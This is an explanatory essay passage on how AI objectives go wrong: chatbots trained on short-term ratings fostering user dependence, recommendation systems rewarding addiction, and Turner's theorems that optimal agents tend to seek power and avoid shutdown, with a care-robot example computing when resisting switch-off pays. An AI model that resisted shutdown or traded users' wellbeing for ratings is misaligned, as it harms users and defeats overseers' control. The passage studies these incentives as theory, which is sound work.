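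Suppose a reassuring conversation is worth 2 points tonight but makes each later day 0.05 points worse, because the user becomes less able to cope with disagreement. For someone with two weeks to live, the total is $2 - 14 \times 0.05 = 1.3$. For someone who feels the effect for a year, it is about −16. Tonight's rating is the same in both cases. A score taken a year from now would include the harm but not tonight's comfort, so the objective has to count both.

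Denton and colleagues base their argument on existing research and report no new experiment. Some of the studies they review found that AI companions reduce loneliness, and people who already have some social contact may benefit over the long term. Other studies link heavy use to dependence and to less patience with other people. Denton and colleagues also say that training on short-term ratings is not the only cause of such problems, and that it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular habit of a chatbot. Their review gives good reason to measure long-term effects, but it doesn't establish how large they are.

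Developers can measure over a longer period and still measure the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues give the example of recommendation systems, which choose what people see online. Many companies switched from counting clicks to measuring how long users stayed with the service, which can reward addiction. Denton and colleagues also warn against replacing what people want now with one fixed idea of what is good for them. A nurse faces this problem on a smaller scale when deciding whether to reassure a frightened patient or tell her something she needs to know.

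### Power-seeking

The agents above misbehave because a designer left something out of the score or put in something that didn't belong. Turner asked whether agents with almost any objective would tend to seek power, meaning roughly the ability to achieve many different goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), he and his colleagues measured the power of a state by the average, over many reward functions, of the best result an agent could get from there. They then proved that, for most reward functions, the best policy keeps more options open. The theorem has several conditions:

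- The world is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- Rewards depend only on the state.
- The agent follows an optimal policy. For the results about avoiding shutdown, it also cares almost entirely about its long-run average reward.
- The world has a certain symmetry. By swapping states around, we can turn the options that remain after one action into some of the options that remain after the other.

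"Most" here means that if you rearrange the values of any reward function among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour the action that leaves more options open as favour the action that leaves fewer.

A small example shows how the result depends on what the objective scores. Suppose a care robot first decides whether to let staff switch it off. If it stays on, it spends each of the next nine hours in one of two rooms. If it is off, it stays in a cupboard. If we assign different utilities to the possibilities in random order, we can work out how often the best one requires staying on by counting them.

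| What the utility depends on | Possibilities if off | Possibilities if on | Chance that the best requires staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end state | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| The history of states | 1 | 512 | 99.8% |
| The history of states and commands | 512 | 512 | 50% |

Scoring the history of states makes avoiding shutdown more likely to be optimal, because a robot that stays on can produce far more histories. The last row assumes that after staff switch the robot off, it can still issue one of two commands every hour, although the commands do nothing. Turner described the same pattern in a 2021 essay, in which the tendency is moderate for objectives over states, strong for objectives over histories of observations, and absent for objectives over histories that also include actions.

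The 50% in the last row is not very reassuring, because it depends on counting objectives that score a robot on which useless commands it issues in a cupboard, such as Shah's objective for the robot that twitches. If we allow only objectives about what patients experience, those 512 possibilities become one again. So valuing histories is not in itself a safety measure.

The theorem doesn't predict what any particular agent will do. Designers don't choose objectives at random, and they could choose one that favours shutdown. Trained systems also needn't follow optimal policies, and Turner has since warned against applying the theorem to them directly. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many non-optimal decision procedures, as long as changing a procedure's settings can easily redirect it towards different outcomes.

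For a particular objective, we can check whether a robot has an incentive to resist being switched off. Suppose a robot maximises the sum of the patient's daily scores over ten days, and staff want to switch it off after day five. If nobody else will care for her, allowing the shutdown lowers the total by $5 \times 1 - 5 \times (-4) = 25$ points. If a nurse will take over and keep her just as comfortable, the shutdown doesn't change the total.
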